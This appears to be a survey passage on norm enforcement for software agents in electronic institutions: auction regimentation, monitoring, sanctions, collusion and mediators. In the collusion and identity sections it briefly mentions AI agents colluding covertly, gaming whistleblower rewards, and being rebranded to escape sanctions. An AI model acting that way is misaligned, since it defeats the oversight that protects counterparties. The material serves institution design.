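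The agent has enough credit, so the bid counts. When the auctioneer declares the sale, the software deducts 120 euros in the same step, so the fisherman does not have to worry about a winner who refuses to pay. In the centrifuge auction, the winner had 48 hours to pay and could back out or disappear before then.

The agent has 180 euros left and bids 200 for a box of prawns. The software discards the bid, and the other buyers can keep bidding. The traditional market has a harsher rule. The auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price, and the buyer cannot return until the accounting office has restored its credit. In both cases, a buyer without enough money cannot win the prawns and leave the fisherman unpaid.

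When an institution runs several auctions at the same time, an agent might try to spend the same 180 euros twice. Fornara and colleagues point out that each agent has a single credit value for the whole institution, which changes whenever the agent commits to pay in any scene. The program must prevent two scenes from reading this value before either has reduced it, or both bids could pass. d'Inverno and colleagues treat keeping such values correct as outside the scope of their model.

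When the auction ends, the agent can go to the accountant's office or the exit. Only buyers with no purchases on their list can leave, so the agent must first pay its invoice and collect the hake. The house neither stores nor delivers fish, and this rule saves it from having to track down buyers who left without their purchases.

### What regimentation achieves and what it costs

The market's refusals are examples of regimentation, which means making a forbidden action impossible within the system. Its main strength is that the other party's intentions stop mattering. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, doubting that a partner is willing to perform lowers trust in the whole deal. With regimentation, the fisherman doesn't need to judge whether a buyer is willing to pay, because a dishonest buyer can take only the same actions as an honest one.

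The protection extends to honest agents with faulty programs, such as a buyer whose bug makes it bid ten times its budget. It also works without a reputation system. A cheat who comes back under a new name gains nothing, because every account faces the same credit check.

But a regimented procedure cannot make exceptions. If the restaurant's transfer to the auction house arrives ten minutes late, the software discards the bid. An auctioneer who has known the owner for twenty years might accept it anyway, and the fisherman would probably be glad. Vázquez-Salceda's case for tolerating some violations applies here, and d'Inverno and colleagues report a further argument that legal systems let people break rules and then respond, and software institutions may have to serve the same function.

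Regimentation also enforces the designer's mistakes. The detailed listing of messages that d'Inverno and colleagues give for their auction seems to contain one. It allows the auctioneer to declare a sale only if the current price is at or below the reserve price, but the auctioneer may call only prices above the reserve. The condition apparently belongs to the withdrawal of unsold boxes of fish. A human auctioneer would ignore the mistake, but software that followed the listing literally would accept the winning bid and then be unable to declare the sale.

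Such errors can be hard to catch in advance. The same researchers demonstrate a check that every role able to enter a scene also has a path out of it. The faulty auction passes because the check covers the links in the graph but not the conditions attached to them.

A human procedure can fail among software agents even when it is copied correctly. In the traditional market, the auctioneer resolves a tie by starting again at a higher price. Noriega observes that two agents with the same strategy may keep tying and stall the auction, so the electronic market needs a separate tie-breaking rule.

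Designers can choose how much to regiment. Fornara and colleagues describe an extension of the software around AMELI that rejects some messages outright but admits others and then responds to them as violations. They think electronic markets may need full regimentation, while systems for resolving conflicts may not. This division seems sensible, because a late objection to a rule in a market can lose someone a sale, while the parties to a dispute often need to say things nobody planned for.

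### A common law without a central server

AMELI's governors rely on shared managers that keep track of each scene. Law-governed interaction, which the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky developed at Rutgers University, needs no such central component. Each agent communicates through its own controller, a trusted program that holds the group's law and a small record about that agent, called its control state. When the agent sends a message, the controller uses the law and the control state to determine whether to forward, alter or block the message, and whether to update the control state. The recipient's controller applies the same law before it delivers the message.

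A law might give each buying agent a budget and reduce it with every order. If the laboratory's agent starts with 500 euros and orders filters for 80, its controller deducts the 80 and forwards the order. If the agent later tries to order a centrifuge for 450 euros, the controller blocks the message because its record shows only 420 euros left.

The seller's agent can rely on the order without any information about the laboratory's finances, as long as the order came from a genuine controller operating under the law they share. The controllers establish this between themselves, using certificates and a digital fingerprint of the law's text.

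No central server is necessary because the law may refer only to events at a single agent and to that agent's own record. Each new agent comes with its own controller, so no single machine has to process all the messages.

This restriction makes some rules awkward to express. A buyer's controller cannot determine whether its agent was the first to bid, so an auction still needs one participant to collect the bids. A law limits what that participant may do with them. In AMELI, the manager of the auction scene receives every bid and can apply the rule directly. d'Inverno and colleagues also discuss a distributed variant of their own design, in which each agent has a plug-in that takes over the work of the institution's components.

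### Contracts that the agents negotiate

Under both designs, someone has to write the rules before the agents start dealing with each other. Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, objects that AMELI-type institutions leave almost no room for agents to establish norms between themselves while the system is running. Companies create such norms every time they sign a contract. Lopes Cardoso's institution therefore helps agents find partners and negotiate terms, then adds the finished contract to the norms it monitors and enforces.

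The agents do not have to negotiate every term from scratch. Lopes Cardoso gives the example of a wholesaler who agrees on general contracts with manufacturers once a year and then places individual orders under them. In the institution, an order likewise inherits the terms of the general contract, which inherits the institution's default norms. At each level, the parties can replace a term that does not suit them.

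Suppose the laboratory has an annual contract with a filter supplier that allows five days for delivery and thirty for payment. For an urgent order, the two agents agree on delivery within two days and say nothing about payment. The institution takes the two-day delivery deadline from the order and the thirty-day payment deadline from the annual contract.

Lopes Cardoso also treats deadlines more flexibly than the fish market treats credit. Each obligation is owed by one particular agent to another and has an earliest and a latest date. Anything done outside that window is a "temporal violation", and what follows depends partly on the agent who is owed the obligation. If the filters arrive on the third day, the laboratory can accept them, since late filters may be better than none, or hold the supplier to the contract if it has already bought replacements elsewhere. Under this approach, the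 two parties would settle between themselves what to do about the late bank transfer that lost the restaurant its bid.

This flexibility makes protection less certain. A supplier in Lopes Cardoso's institution can still take payment and ship nothing, so the laboratory's protection depends on whether the institution detects the breach and how it responds. Fornara and colleagues, who include the designers of both systems, add that agents in Lopes Cardoso's framework can interact freely without the institution detecting it.

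Regimentation is therefore the stronger safeguard for quick, standardised exchanges in which the institution already controls the money. Negotiated contracts suit longer relationships, where much of the performance happens outside the software and nobody can foresee every exception.

### What gets past the environment

The fish market can discard invalid bids, but it cannot detect agreements that buyers make outside it. Two buyers might agree by telephone not to bid until the price of a box of hake has fallen to 95 euros, although one of them would have paid 120. The fisherman then loses 25 euros, and the environment detects no violation because the protocol allows buyers to stay silent. The reserve price limits the loss, because the house withdraws the box once the price falls to 90 euros.

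Software makes this kind of coordination easier. Noriega describes MASFIT, a system for bidding remotely in the fish auctions of several ports at once. A buyer can use it to deploy a team of agents that share a plan and report to one another. Rival buyers could link their agents in the same way without telling the auction house.

The software also accepts a false statement if its form is correct. The auctioneer's offer has to give a box number, a type of fish, a weight and a price, and the software can check that all four are there, but it cannot weigh the box. If a box labelled 12 kilos contains only 9, every message in the auction is valid and the restaurant still pays for 3 kilos of fish it does not get. An agent bidding from another town has to rely on the data because it cannot look at the fish as a buyer in the hall can.

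Auction houses dealt with these problems long before they used software. The house's own staff weigh and label the fish, so a fisherman has no chance to misstate the weight, and the buyer relies on the staff instead. Noriega calls such arrangements grounding conventions, because they tie the terms used inside the institution to things in the world. Opening a credit line is another example, since the number in a buyer's credit attribute protects the fisherman only if it corresponds to money the house can collect.

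Other arrangements, which Noriega calls enabling conventions, make acts inside the institution count outside it. The house needs the right to draw on the buyer's credit line, and ownership of the fish has to pass to the buyer. Fishermen also have to bring their catch to the auction rather than sell it on the quay, where none of the market's protections apply. Contracts between the house, its customers and their banks usually contain these commitments. If a fisherman sells on the quay, the house has to rely on the contract, because the sale doesn't go through its software.

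Payment is the easiest act to connect to a message. In the fish market, the auctioneer's declaration can trigger an electronic transfer from the buyer's bank account, so the message and the payment are practically one event. Delivery is harder, because someone has to observe it. In Lopes Cardoso's framework, as Fornara and colleagues explain, trusted third parties have the power to establish what has happened, and in the basic version they can report movements of goods, money and information. The supplier's own claim to have shipped the filters would therefore not be enough. A bank could confirm that the laboratory has paid, and a courier could confirm that a parcel has arrived.

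A courier who delivers a sealed parcel doesn't know what is in it, so the laboratory might also want an inspector to open it before the marketplace releases the payment. How much this helps depends on how often the inspector is right. The 20% threshold for the original filter purchase assumed that the inspector was always right.

If the inspector mistakenly passes one bad parcel in ten, the laboratory loses the full 80 euros on that parcel and 5 euros' worth of time on each of the other nine, so its average loss from a bad seller is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.50 euros. With 20 euros to gain from a good seller, the threshold rises to 12.5/(20 + 12.5), or about 38%. If the inspector passes half of all bad parcels, the threshold is 68%, not far below the 80% that applies with no safeguard.

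## What happens when an agent breaks a norm?

An institution that cannot prevent every breach must decide in advance how to respond to one. Criado, Argente and colleagues point out in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions* that agents break norms both for personal gain and to make the organisation work better.

A delivery agent that leaves its assigned route to avoid a flooded road breaks a norm but delivers the parcel. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, suggests that an institution can learn from such cases. If many delivery agents leave the route at the same place, the institution should probably change the route.

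### An unpaid centrifuge, step by step

Vázquez-Salceda divides enforcement into noticing that a norm has become active, detecting a violation, and handling it. Handling a violation means finding out who is responsible, applying a sanction and repairing the damage. Suppose, for example, that the auction house requires a winning buyer to pay within 48 hours and holds a deposit of 200 euros from every bidder. A clinic's agent wins a used centrifuge for 2,000 euros at noon on Monday, and the laboratory's agent comes second with a bid of 1,900.

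The sale activates the norm, so the clinic now owes 2,000 euros and the auction house needs to monitor only that debt, not every bidder. At noon on Wednesday, no money has reached the auction house's account, so the software records a violation.

The house knows that the money is missing but not why. The clinic may have changed its mind, its agent may have crashed, or the house may have sent out the wrong account number. Noriega and colleagues call working out who is at fault "blame assignment", and they point out that the agent bound by a norm is not always at fault when the norm is broken. They also treat software agents as representatives of principals, who must bear the consequences of their agents' actions. So a crash would not excuse the clinic, but a wrong account number from the house would, and the house should then set a new deadline.

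Suppose the clinic found a similar machine for 1,700 euros and dropped the purchase. The house keeps the deposit as a sanction. As a repair, it sells the centrifuge to the laboratory for 1,900 euros and gives the seller 100 euros from the deposit to make up the difference.

Noriega and colleagues distinguish sanctions that compensate the victim from sanctions that discourage the next offence. The deposit easily covered the seller's loss, but it was too small to discourage the clinic, which saved 300 euros by walking away and lost only 200. The house would have needed a deposit of at least 300 euros to make the clinic pay.

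*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) provides a programming language in which designers write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions. In the paper's example, an agent named Alice has three seconds to fulfil an obligation. If Alice misses the deadline, a sanction rule fines it unless it is in an emergency. A second norm gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to collect the fine, and a second sanction rule removes Bob from the system if it fails. An auction house could use the same structure to excuse buyers whose bank has failed and to bind itself to a deadline for compensating the seller.

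Yan and colleagues build on a model of sanctioning in which a "controller" checks whether sanctioned agents behave better afterwards, and a "legislator" revises the norms and sanctions if they do not. If buyers kept abandoning their 200-euro deposits, the controller would notice and the legislator would raise the deposit.

### What a monitor can and cannot observe

The missing payment was easy to detect because the money should have arrived in the auction house's own account. Most theories of norms for software agents assumed that monitors see everything. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) drops this assumption and defines a monitor by what it can tell apart.

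Let r be the actual course of events, and let m(r) be the set of courses of events that the monitor considers possible when r happens. Let N be the set of courses of events that comply with the norm. The monitor detects a violation if nothing in m(r) belongs to N, and it detects compliance if everything in m(r) does. If only some of m(r) belongs to N, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent has broken the norm.

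A courier's report shows when a parcel arrived but not what it contained. It can therefore reveal a breach of the norm "deliver a parcel by Friday" but not of the norm "deliver the filters that the buyer ordered".

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if every violation it reports really happened, and complete if it reports every violation. Honest agents need soundness so that they aren't falsely accused, while victims need completeness so that violations against them are reported. A monitor with gaps in its view is still sound, because the possibilities it leaves open always include what actually happened. False accusations come from monitors that rule out what actually happened, as a faulty camera might.

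Monitors that each miss some violations can together detect them all. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the stretch together. A monitor that detects only when the left car gets through first misses the case where both cars enter and leave at the same time.

In the car example, three monitors each check one thing about the right car when the left car enters: whether it is still waiting, whether it is already on the narrow stretch, or whether it is entering too. None is complete on its own, but together they detect every violation and never raise a false alarm. A marketplace could similarly combine reports from a bank, a courier and an inspector. Checking whether a combination is enough can be slow for a large system, because the problem is PSPACE-complete,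 as hard as verifying the system's behaviour.

Prohibitions are usually harder to monitor than obligations. Noriega and colleagues explain that an agent that has fulfilled an obligation has an interest in proving it. If the clinic had paid, it would gladly have shown a receipt. But a bidder cannot prove that it never made a telephone call, so to enforce a ban on secret agreements, the auction house would have to monitor every channel the bidders might use.

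Public purchasers partly get around this by adding an obligation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes certificates in which bidders formally declare that they have not consulted their competitors. Anyone can check whether a bidder has signed. The certificate does not stop bidders from consulting each other, but it makes prosecution easier if they are later found out.

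### The same water, sold twice

Some breaches are discovered only when two agents interfere with each other. Criado and colleagues studied this problem in mWater, an electronic market for rights to use water in a Spanish river basin. A user may draw water only with its own right or under an agreement that transfers someone else's. The parties must register each transfer within fifteen days and wait for the basin authority to approve it, but the platform cannot force them to start the registration.

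Suppose user A sells its water right to B for June to August, and neither registers the sale. The authority's records still show A as the holder, so A sells the same right to C for July to September. C registers the purchase and gets approval. In July C tries to draw the water and finds none, because B is already using it. The platform had no sign of a breach until then. Criado and colleagues note that such double sales happen in Spain, since nobody can monitor all the negotiations between water users.

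They let users report breaches and provide a procedure for resolving the conflict. C can negotiate with B, with or without a mediator, but the outcome does not bind them. Either can then go to arbitration, which is binding. C states its grievance, both sides present their case, and B produces its agreement with A. The jury finds that A and B failed to register their sale and that A sold the right twice, and it sanctions both. C also needs a repair, such as a refund from A, because the sanctions do not compensate C for the lost water.

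This procedure works only if someone is harmed and notices it. If C had never wanted the water, the unregistered sale to B would probably have stayed hidden. The procedure can also take effect too late, since C finds out about the sale only when it needs the water. Criado and colleagues also stress that the institution must be able to identify every agent, because otherwise it cannot summon the parties.

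A jury would be too slow for a system that produces thousands of conflicts an hour. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes automating the assignment of responsibility. Software keeps a tamper-evident record of events and uses statistical tests to estimate which events influenced later ones. For different groups of agents, it then estimates whether the harmful event would still have happened if only that group had acted. An agent's share of responsibility is the average change in this estimate when the agent is added to a group. In simulations where a tenth of the agents were hostile, the software ranked the right agent as most responsible 97% of the time.

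An agent can help cause a conflict without being at fault for it. C's failed attempt to draw water would not have happened without A's double sale, B's use of the water and C's own purchase. A rule that measures only causal influence would assign A, B and C a third of the responsibility each, although C followed every norm. The software can narrow down the suspects, but someone still has to compare what each of them did with what the norms required.

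### Giving agents a reason to watch each other

Monitoring costs money, and the institution may not want to pay for all of it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) passes the work to the agents themselves. In its model, agents post content such as prices or calls for tenders, and a norm forbids inaccurate or abusive posts. Each post costs one token. Agents running low on tokens volunteer to check other agents' posts, and the system picks one volunteer at random.

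The checker earns tokens only if it finds a violation. If one post in five breaks the norm by accident, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post. Other agents pay the reward, so the total number of tokens stays constant. If enough agents care about future rounds, there is an equilibrium in which volunteers check every post and catch every violation.

Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the norm on purpose. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. The checkers would then never earn a reward, so they would stop checking and claim to have found nothing. Agents would notice that they could get away with bad posts and submit them again.

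Alechina and colleagues therefore aim for a small, steady rate of violations. If a bad post that gets through is worth κ times as much as a good one, the system orders a check with probability 1 − 1/κ. For κ = 4, it checks three posts in four. A bad post then succeeds a quarter of the time and is worth 4 × ¼ = 1 on average, the same as a good post. The system checks more often when violations rise above the target and less often when they fall below it. The designer can choose any target above zero, since checkers must always have something to find. At a target of 1%, a checker earns 100 tokens about once per hundred checks.

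The scheme does not rely on fines, which an agent could avoid by leaving. It assumes that a checker can prove a violation almost instantly, so nobody disputes whether a post was bad. This assumption is realistic for a copied photograph but much less so for a complaint about the quality of filters. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may file false reports against competitors when evidence is ambiguous, and that the work of verifying them could overwhelm the system.

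Outsiders cannot check a secret agreement, so competition authorities reward insiders who report one. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for running a cartel. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. An auction house could similarly return the deposit of the first colluding buyer that hands over its message logs. Idowu and colleagues see two difficulties with using this approach on AI agents. Agents may have learned to coordinate without any internal record of an agreement, so they have nothing to confess. They may also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

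### How large does a sanction have to be?

A buyer or seller that cares only about money will compare what it gains from a breach with what it expects to lose. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as a deterrence condition:

pS ≥ gain from the breach.

S is the total loss if the institution imposes the sanction, including fines and business lost during a suspension, and p is the chance of that sanction. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define the gain per round but p over a whole monitoring window. When the window covers several rounds, the gain has to cover the same rounds.

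Suppose two sellers secretly agree to keep their prices high, and each gains 100 euros a round. A monitoring program examines five rounds at a time and has a 0.5 chance of detecting the agreement. Each seller gains 500 euros over the five rounds, so the sanction must be at least 500/0.5 = 1,000 euros to offset the gain on average. A designer who used the gain from a single round would set the sanction at 200 euros, and each seller would then gain 500 euros at an expected cost of only 100.

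This calculation assumes that the sellers keep their profits even if the institution catches them. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for holding firms in a supply chain accountable for false reports, also covers the case where detection cancels the gain. The sanction then has to exceed the gain multiplied by (1 − p)/p. For a gain of 500 euros, the two cases compare as follows:

| Chance of detection | Sanction needed if the offender keeps the gain | Sanction needed if the institution takes the gain back |
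|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 556 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

When detection is likely, recovering the money provides most of the deterrence and the additional penalty can be small, but recovery hardly helps when detection is unlikely. *ECO/CPO-DAG* notes that offenders can make detection less likely by agreeing not to report each other, which raises the sanction needed to deter them.

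Slow detection also raises the required sanction, because the offender keeps profiting until it is caught. In Alqithami's simulations, the software took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation, and 177 or more in a quarter of cases. A breach worth 100 euros a step would earn 7,100 euros in 71 steps, so a fixed sanction of 1,000 euros would be too small to deter it. The institution would need a sanction that grows with the length of the breach.

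### What false alarms cost the honest

So far the calculation has ignored the possibility that the monitor accuses an honest agent. Let q be the chance that this happens in one monitoring window. An honest agent then loses qS on average, so honesty no longer protects it completely. A seller deciding whether to cheat compares an expected loss of pS with one of qS, and the deterrence condition becomes

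(p − q)S ≥ gain from the breach.

With p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and a gain of 500 euros, the sanction has to rise from 1,000 to 1,111 euros. An honest seller then loses about 56 euros per window on average to wrongful sanctions. If q doubles to 0.1, the sanction has to be 1,250 euros, and the honest seller's average loss rises to 125 euros. A higher rate of false alarms therefore makes wrongful sanctions both more frequent and larger.

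The problem is worse when few agents cheat. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sellers cheat. With the original error rates, the monitor catches 10 of them and falsely accuses 49 of the 980 honest sellers, so more than four in five accused sellers are innocent.

Honest agents may also change their behaviour to avoid suspicion. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive sanctions could discourage useful cooperation, since two companies that share a delivery van can look much like two companies dividing up a market. Alqithami considers an unnecessary intervention in a safety-critical system nearly as harmful as failing to intervene.

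A dispute procedure can reduce these costs. Suppose appeals overturn four in five false accusations but also one in ten true ones. Then q falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and p from 0.5 to 0.45. The required sanction rises slightly, to 1,136 euros, but the honest seller's average loss falls from 56 to 11 euros. Honest sellers benefit if the procedure costs them less than the about 45 euros it saves.

The institution can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Idowu and colleagues recommend closer observation after a weak signal, an audit or restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when the institution is highly confident. An honest seller that triggers a weak signal then faces closer observation instead of losing 1,111 euros.

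### Fines, bad records and exclusion

An institution has several kinds of sanction to choose from, and each depends on something different:

| Sanction | For the clinic that did not pay | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Material | It loses its deposit or pays a fine | Money that the institution holds or can collect |
| Reputational | Sellers can see the unpaid purchase in its record | Other agents reading the record and acting on it |
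| Loss of capabilities | It can no longer bid above 500 euros | Control over the tools or permissions the agent uses |
| Exclusion | It cannot bid for a month, or ever again | The clinic wanting to come back |

Idowu and colleagues also discuss penalties that act directly on a learning agent's rewards. They describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues that penalized pricing programs whenever their price exceeded the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. The researchers could write the penalty into the programs' learning rule, but an institution that admits other people's agents can't change how those agents learn. It has to take money or opportunities away from the principal and leave the principal to correct its agent.

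Exclusion can also be gradual. Idowu and colleagues begin with "soft" exclusion, where an agent may still trade but only with a limited set of partners or under close supervision. The next step is a temporary ban, and the last is a permanent one. A permanent ban protects other agents from the offender, but it also ends the institution's influence over the offender, whereas an agent facing a one-month ban still has a reason to pay its debts.

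Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use graduated sanctions in their simulated market. A firm moves from "active" to "warning", then to "fined" and finally to "suspended". Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can return to good standing through a clean record or by earning credits. They argue that a firm with no way to regain good standing would have more reason to hide its behaviour than to improve it. The software records each case, its evidence and the resulting change of status in a log whose entries nobody can alter, so a firm that disputes a fine can check the record.

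A ladder of sanctions is lenient towards agents that make an honest mistake, but it weakens deterrence for agents that plan to offend only once. If the first offence brings only a warning, S is close to zero for that offence. The deterrent comes from the later steps, so the institution must be able to recognise repeat offenders.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent that can open new accounts can avoid escalating penalties. Each time it cheats and receives a warning, it can abandon that account and start again as "active" in a new one. It can escape a bad reputation, a permanent ban or an unpaid fine in the same way. The most the institution can make it lose is its deposit, the cost of a new account and the value of its good record.

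Suppose a new account costs 20 euros and the agent has no deposit or record to lose. Even if the institution announces a fine of 1,000 euros, the agent can abandon its account and open another for 20. With a 0.5 chance of detection, its expected loss is 10 euros, so the fine deters only breaches worth no more than that.

Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who told invented stories of illness and abuse in an online group for people with eating disorders. Members found out and drove her away, but she reappeared in other support groups with new stories. In another group, for parents of premature babies, a similar deception led members to agree that a coordinator should verify their identities. The suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

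In Friedman and Resnick's model, the "dues" imposed on newcomers can make it unprofitable to cheat and start again. A player gains 1 by cheating an honest partner. If the cheater returns under a new name and meets an established player, the established player cheats the returning player, who gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the player has at least a 50% chance of staying for another round.

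Alechina and colleagues start new agents without tokens, so a newcomer cannot post until it finds a violation or happens to receive a payment from another agent. If newcomers started with free tokens, an agent could spend them, leave and come back for more without ever checking for violations. The rule prevents this, but an honest new supplier may have to wait before it can advertise.

Instead of making newcomers wait, an institution that needs a sanction of 1,000 euros can demand a deposit of that amount from each of them. This makes the threat credible even if the agent never comes back. An honest newcomer gets the deposit back when it leaves, but it has to find the money first. If it borrows at 8% a year, the deposit costs it 80 euros a year, plus the risk of losing it to a false alarm. The laboratory, which hoped to gain 20 euros from a single purchase of filters, would stay away.

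An entry fee of 1,000 euros would exclude many more newcomers, because they would never get it back. A deposit that grows with the size of the deal would exclude fewer, because the laboratory could leave 20 euros for a small purchase and a few hundred when it bids for a centrifuge.

AI agents can take new names especially easily. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing a barely altered "Model A.1" with a clean record. They consider it an open question how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. The question matters less if the sanction applies to the principal, as Noriega and colleagues propose, because the clinic that did not pay would still be under sanction after replacing its buying program.

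That only helps if the institution knows who the principal is. Noriega and colleagues point out that it is trivial to give everyone an account but difficult to connect that account to a person or organisation in the physical world. The clinic's owner might also register a second company. Friedman and Resnick's unreplaceable identifiers would prevent this only if the issuer could tell that the two companies have the same owner.

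Such an identifier is valid for one "arena", and someone has to decide how large an arena should be. If each marketplace is its own arena, an agent that one marketplace has banned can start afresh at the next. Friedman and Resnick suggest that a collection of support groups could count as one arena, so that exclusion from one group could lead to exclusion from all. Marketplaces could do the same, but an agent that one of them banned by mistake would then have nowhere else to trade while it appealed.

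## Can a third party stand in for trust between the agents?

An agent can escape most sanctions by abandoning its account. A third party can avoid this problem by acting before the deal, either by taking over the agents' decisions or by holding something valuable from each of them.

Suppose the laboratory must send 80 euros at the same moment that the seller must ship the filters. If both perform, each gains 20 euros. If only the seller performs, the laboratory gets filters worth 100 euros for nothing, and if only the laboratory performs, the seller keeps the 80 euros. Whatever the other does, each side does better by holding back, so there is no trade and each misses out on 20 euros.

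Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A version with smaller numbers is easier to work with. An agent cooperates if it performs its side of the deal and defects if it holds back. In each cell, agent A's payoff comes first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2.

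### Delegating the decision

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed solving such dilemmas with a mediator, a third party that agents can let act for them and that follows a plan published in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an agent can always choose to act for itself instead. A mediator therefore has no power over agents that do not use it, unlike the fish market's software, which could block a bid.

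Suppose the mediator's plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| | A delegates | A cooperates on its own | A defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| B delegates | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B cooperates on its own | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B defects on its own | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both A and B delegate, the mediator cooperates for both and A gets 2. If only B delegates, the mediator defects for B, so A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If only A delegates, the mediator defects for A, which is what A would have chosen anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than acting alone, and it is better when B delegates, so A can decide to delegate without judging B's character.

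The mediator must defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, the other agent could defect and get 3, rather than the 2 it would get by also delegating. Each agent would then want the other to delegate while it stayed out.

But the table also shows why agents might ignore a good mediator. If B defects on its own, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so two agents that both expect the other to stay out have no reason to change. Even a small fee for delegating would give them a reason to stay out. An operator can avoid this by charging only when both sides delegate.

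In a symmetric game, all players face the same choices and payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every such game has a mediator that makes the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium, so no agent gains by being the only one not to delegate. In more complicated settings, nobody may know the right plan in advance, so Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the agents. When they trained it only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's choices did not suit them or because they could exploit those who had delegated. Adding constraints that gave each agent a reason to delegate corrected this.

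Larger groups are harder to mediate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a game with three players, who each either keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. If all three contribute, each gets 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. Suppose one player keeps its point instead of delegating to the mediator, and the mediator contributes for the other two. The pool grows from 2 to 3, so the two contributors get 1 each and the outsider gets 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. To remove this incentive, the mediator has to withhold both contributions, which leaves everyone with 1. A single agent that fails to delegate, perhaps because its program has crashed, therefore ends cooperation for all three.

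In these two games, the delegators lose nothing when the mediator punishes an outsider. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a game in which the punishment hurts the delegators too. Agents reserve tables at restaurants, and the mediator punishes an agent that refuses to delegate by sending all the others to the same restaurant.

### Contracts, deposits and escrow

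A contract leaves each agent in charge of its own decision but changes the payoffs. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them defects, it pays the other t. A's payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | t |
| A defects | 3 − t | 1 |

If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 2 > 3 − t, that is, when t > 1. The same condition applies if B defects, so any t above 1 makes cooperation A's better choice whatever B does. With t = 1.5, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting if B cooperates, and 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if B defects. With t = 2, an agent that cooperates gets 2 even if its partner defects, as much as when both cooperate.

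Once the contract is in force, it gives a stronger guarantee than the mediator, because an agent has a positive reason to cooperate even if it expects its partner to defect. But both sides have to sign first. If A expects B to refuse, signing makes no difference, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that refusing the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium.

A contract does little to deter cheating if nobody can collect the payment t. One solution is for each agent to deposit t with a third party before the deal. In the filter purchase, the laboratory would gain 80 euros more by taking the filters without paying than by trading honestly, and the seller would gain 60 euros more by cheating. To deter both, t has to exceed 80 euros. If the laboratory pays first, only the seller can still cheat, so a deposit of just over 60 euros from the seller is enough. These amounts are sufficient only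 if the third party always detects cheating. If it doesn't, the deposits have to be larger, as with sanctions.

Escrow works more like a mediator. The laboratory sends its 80 euros to the third party, and the seller sends the filters there too. If both arrive, the third party exchanges them. If only one arrives, the third party returns it, so an agent that does its part when the other doesn't loses only time.

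Both arrangements are commitments, because the agent gives up something before it has the chance to cheat. An agent that has paid a deposit can still cheat, but it would lose the money. Full escrow takes the payment or the goods out of the agent's control, so it can no longer cheat by keeping them, and nobody has to estimate how tempting it is to cheat. But escrow requires the third party to handle the goods, or at least know whether they have arrived. Deposits are more practical for services such as a week of computing time, which nobody can store and hand over later.

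### A judge who cannot force anyone to pay

Milgrom and colleagues ask what a third party can achieve if it controls neither the agents' actions nor their money. Their model uses the same dilemma with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so an honest deal earns each trader 1. No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can observe other people's deals. A judge keeps the records, and each deal goes through these steps:

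1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee Q to find out whether the partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A trader who was cheated can complain at a cost C, but only if it paid for the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge, who makes no mistakes in the basic model, orders the cheat to pay damages J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If it refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to the permanent record.

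Traders deal honestly only if both have made the enquiry and neither has an unpaid judgment. A trader who cheats and refuses to pay the judgment therefore loses all future honest trade.

Paying damages of J costs the cheat f(J), which can be more than J because some value may be lost in the transfer. As before, α is the payoff from cheating an honest partner (here 2) and δ is the weight of the next deal relative to this one. The system supports honest trade if

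(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left side is the value of all future honest deals, each worth 1 − Q after the fee. If the damages exceeded that value, the cheat would leave the market rather than pay. The term α − 1 on the right is the extra profit from cheating, which the damages have to cancel. The term f(C) ensures that victims recover at least the cost of complaining, since otherwise the judge would never hear about the cheating.

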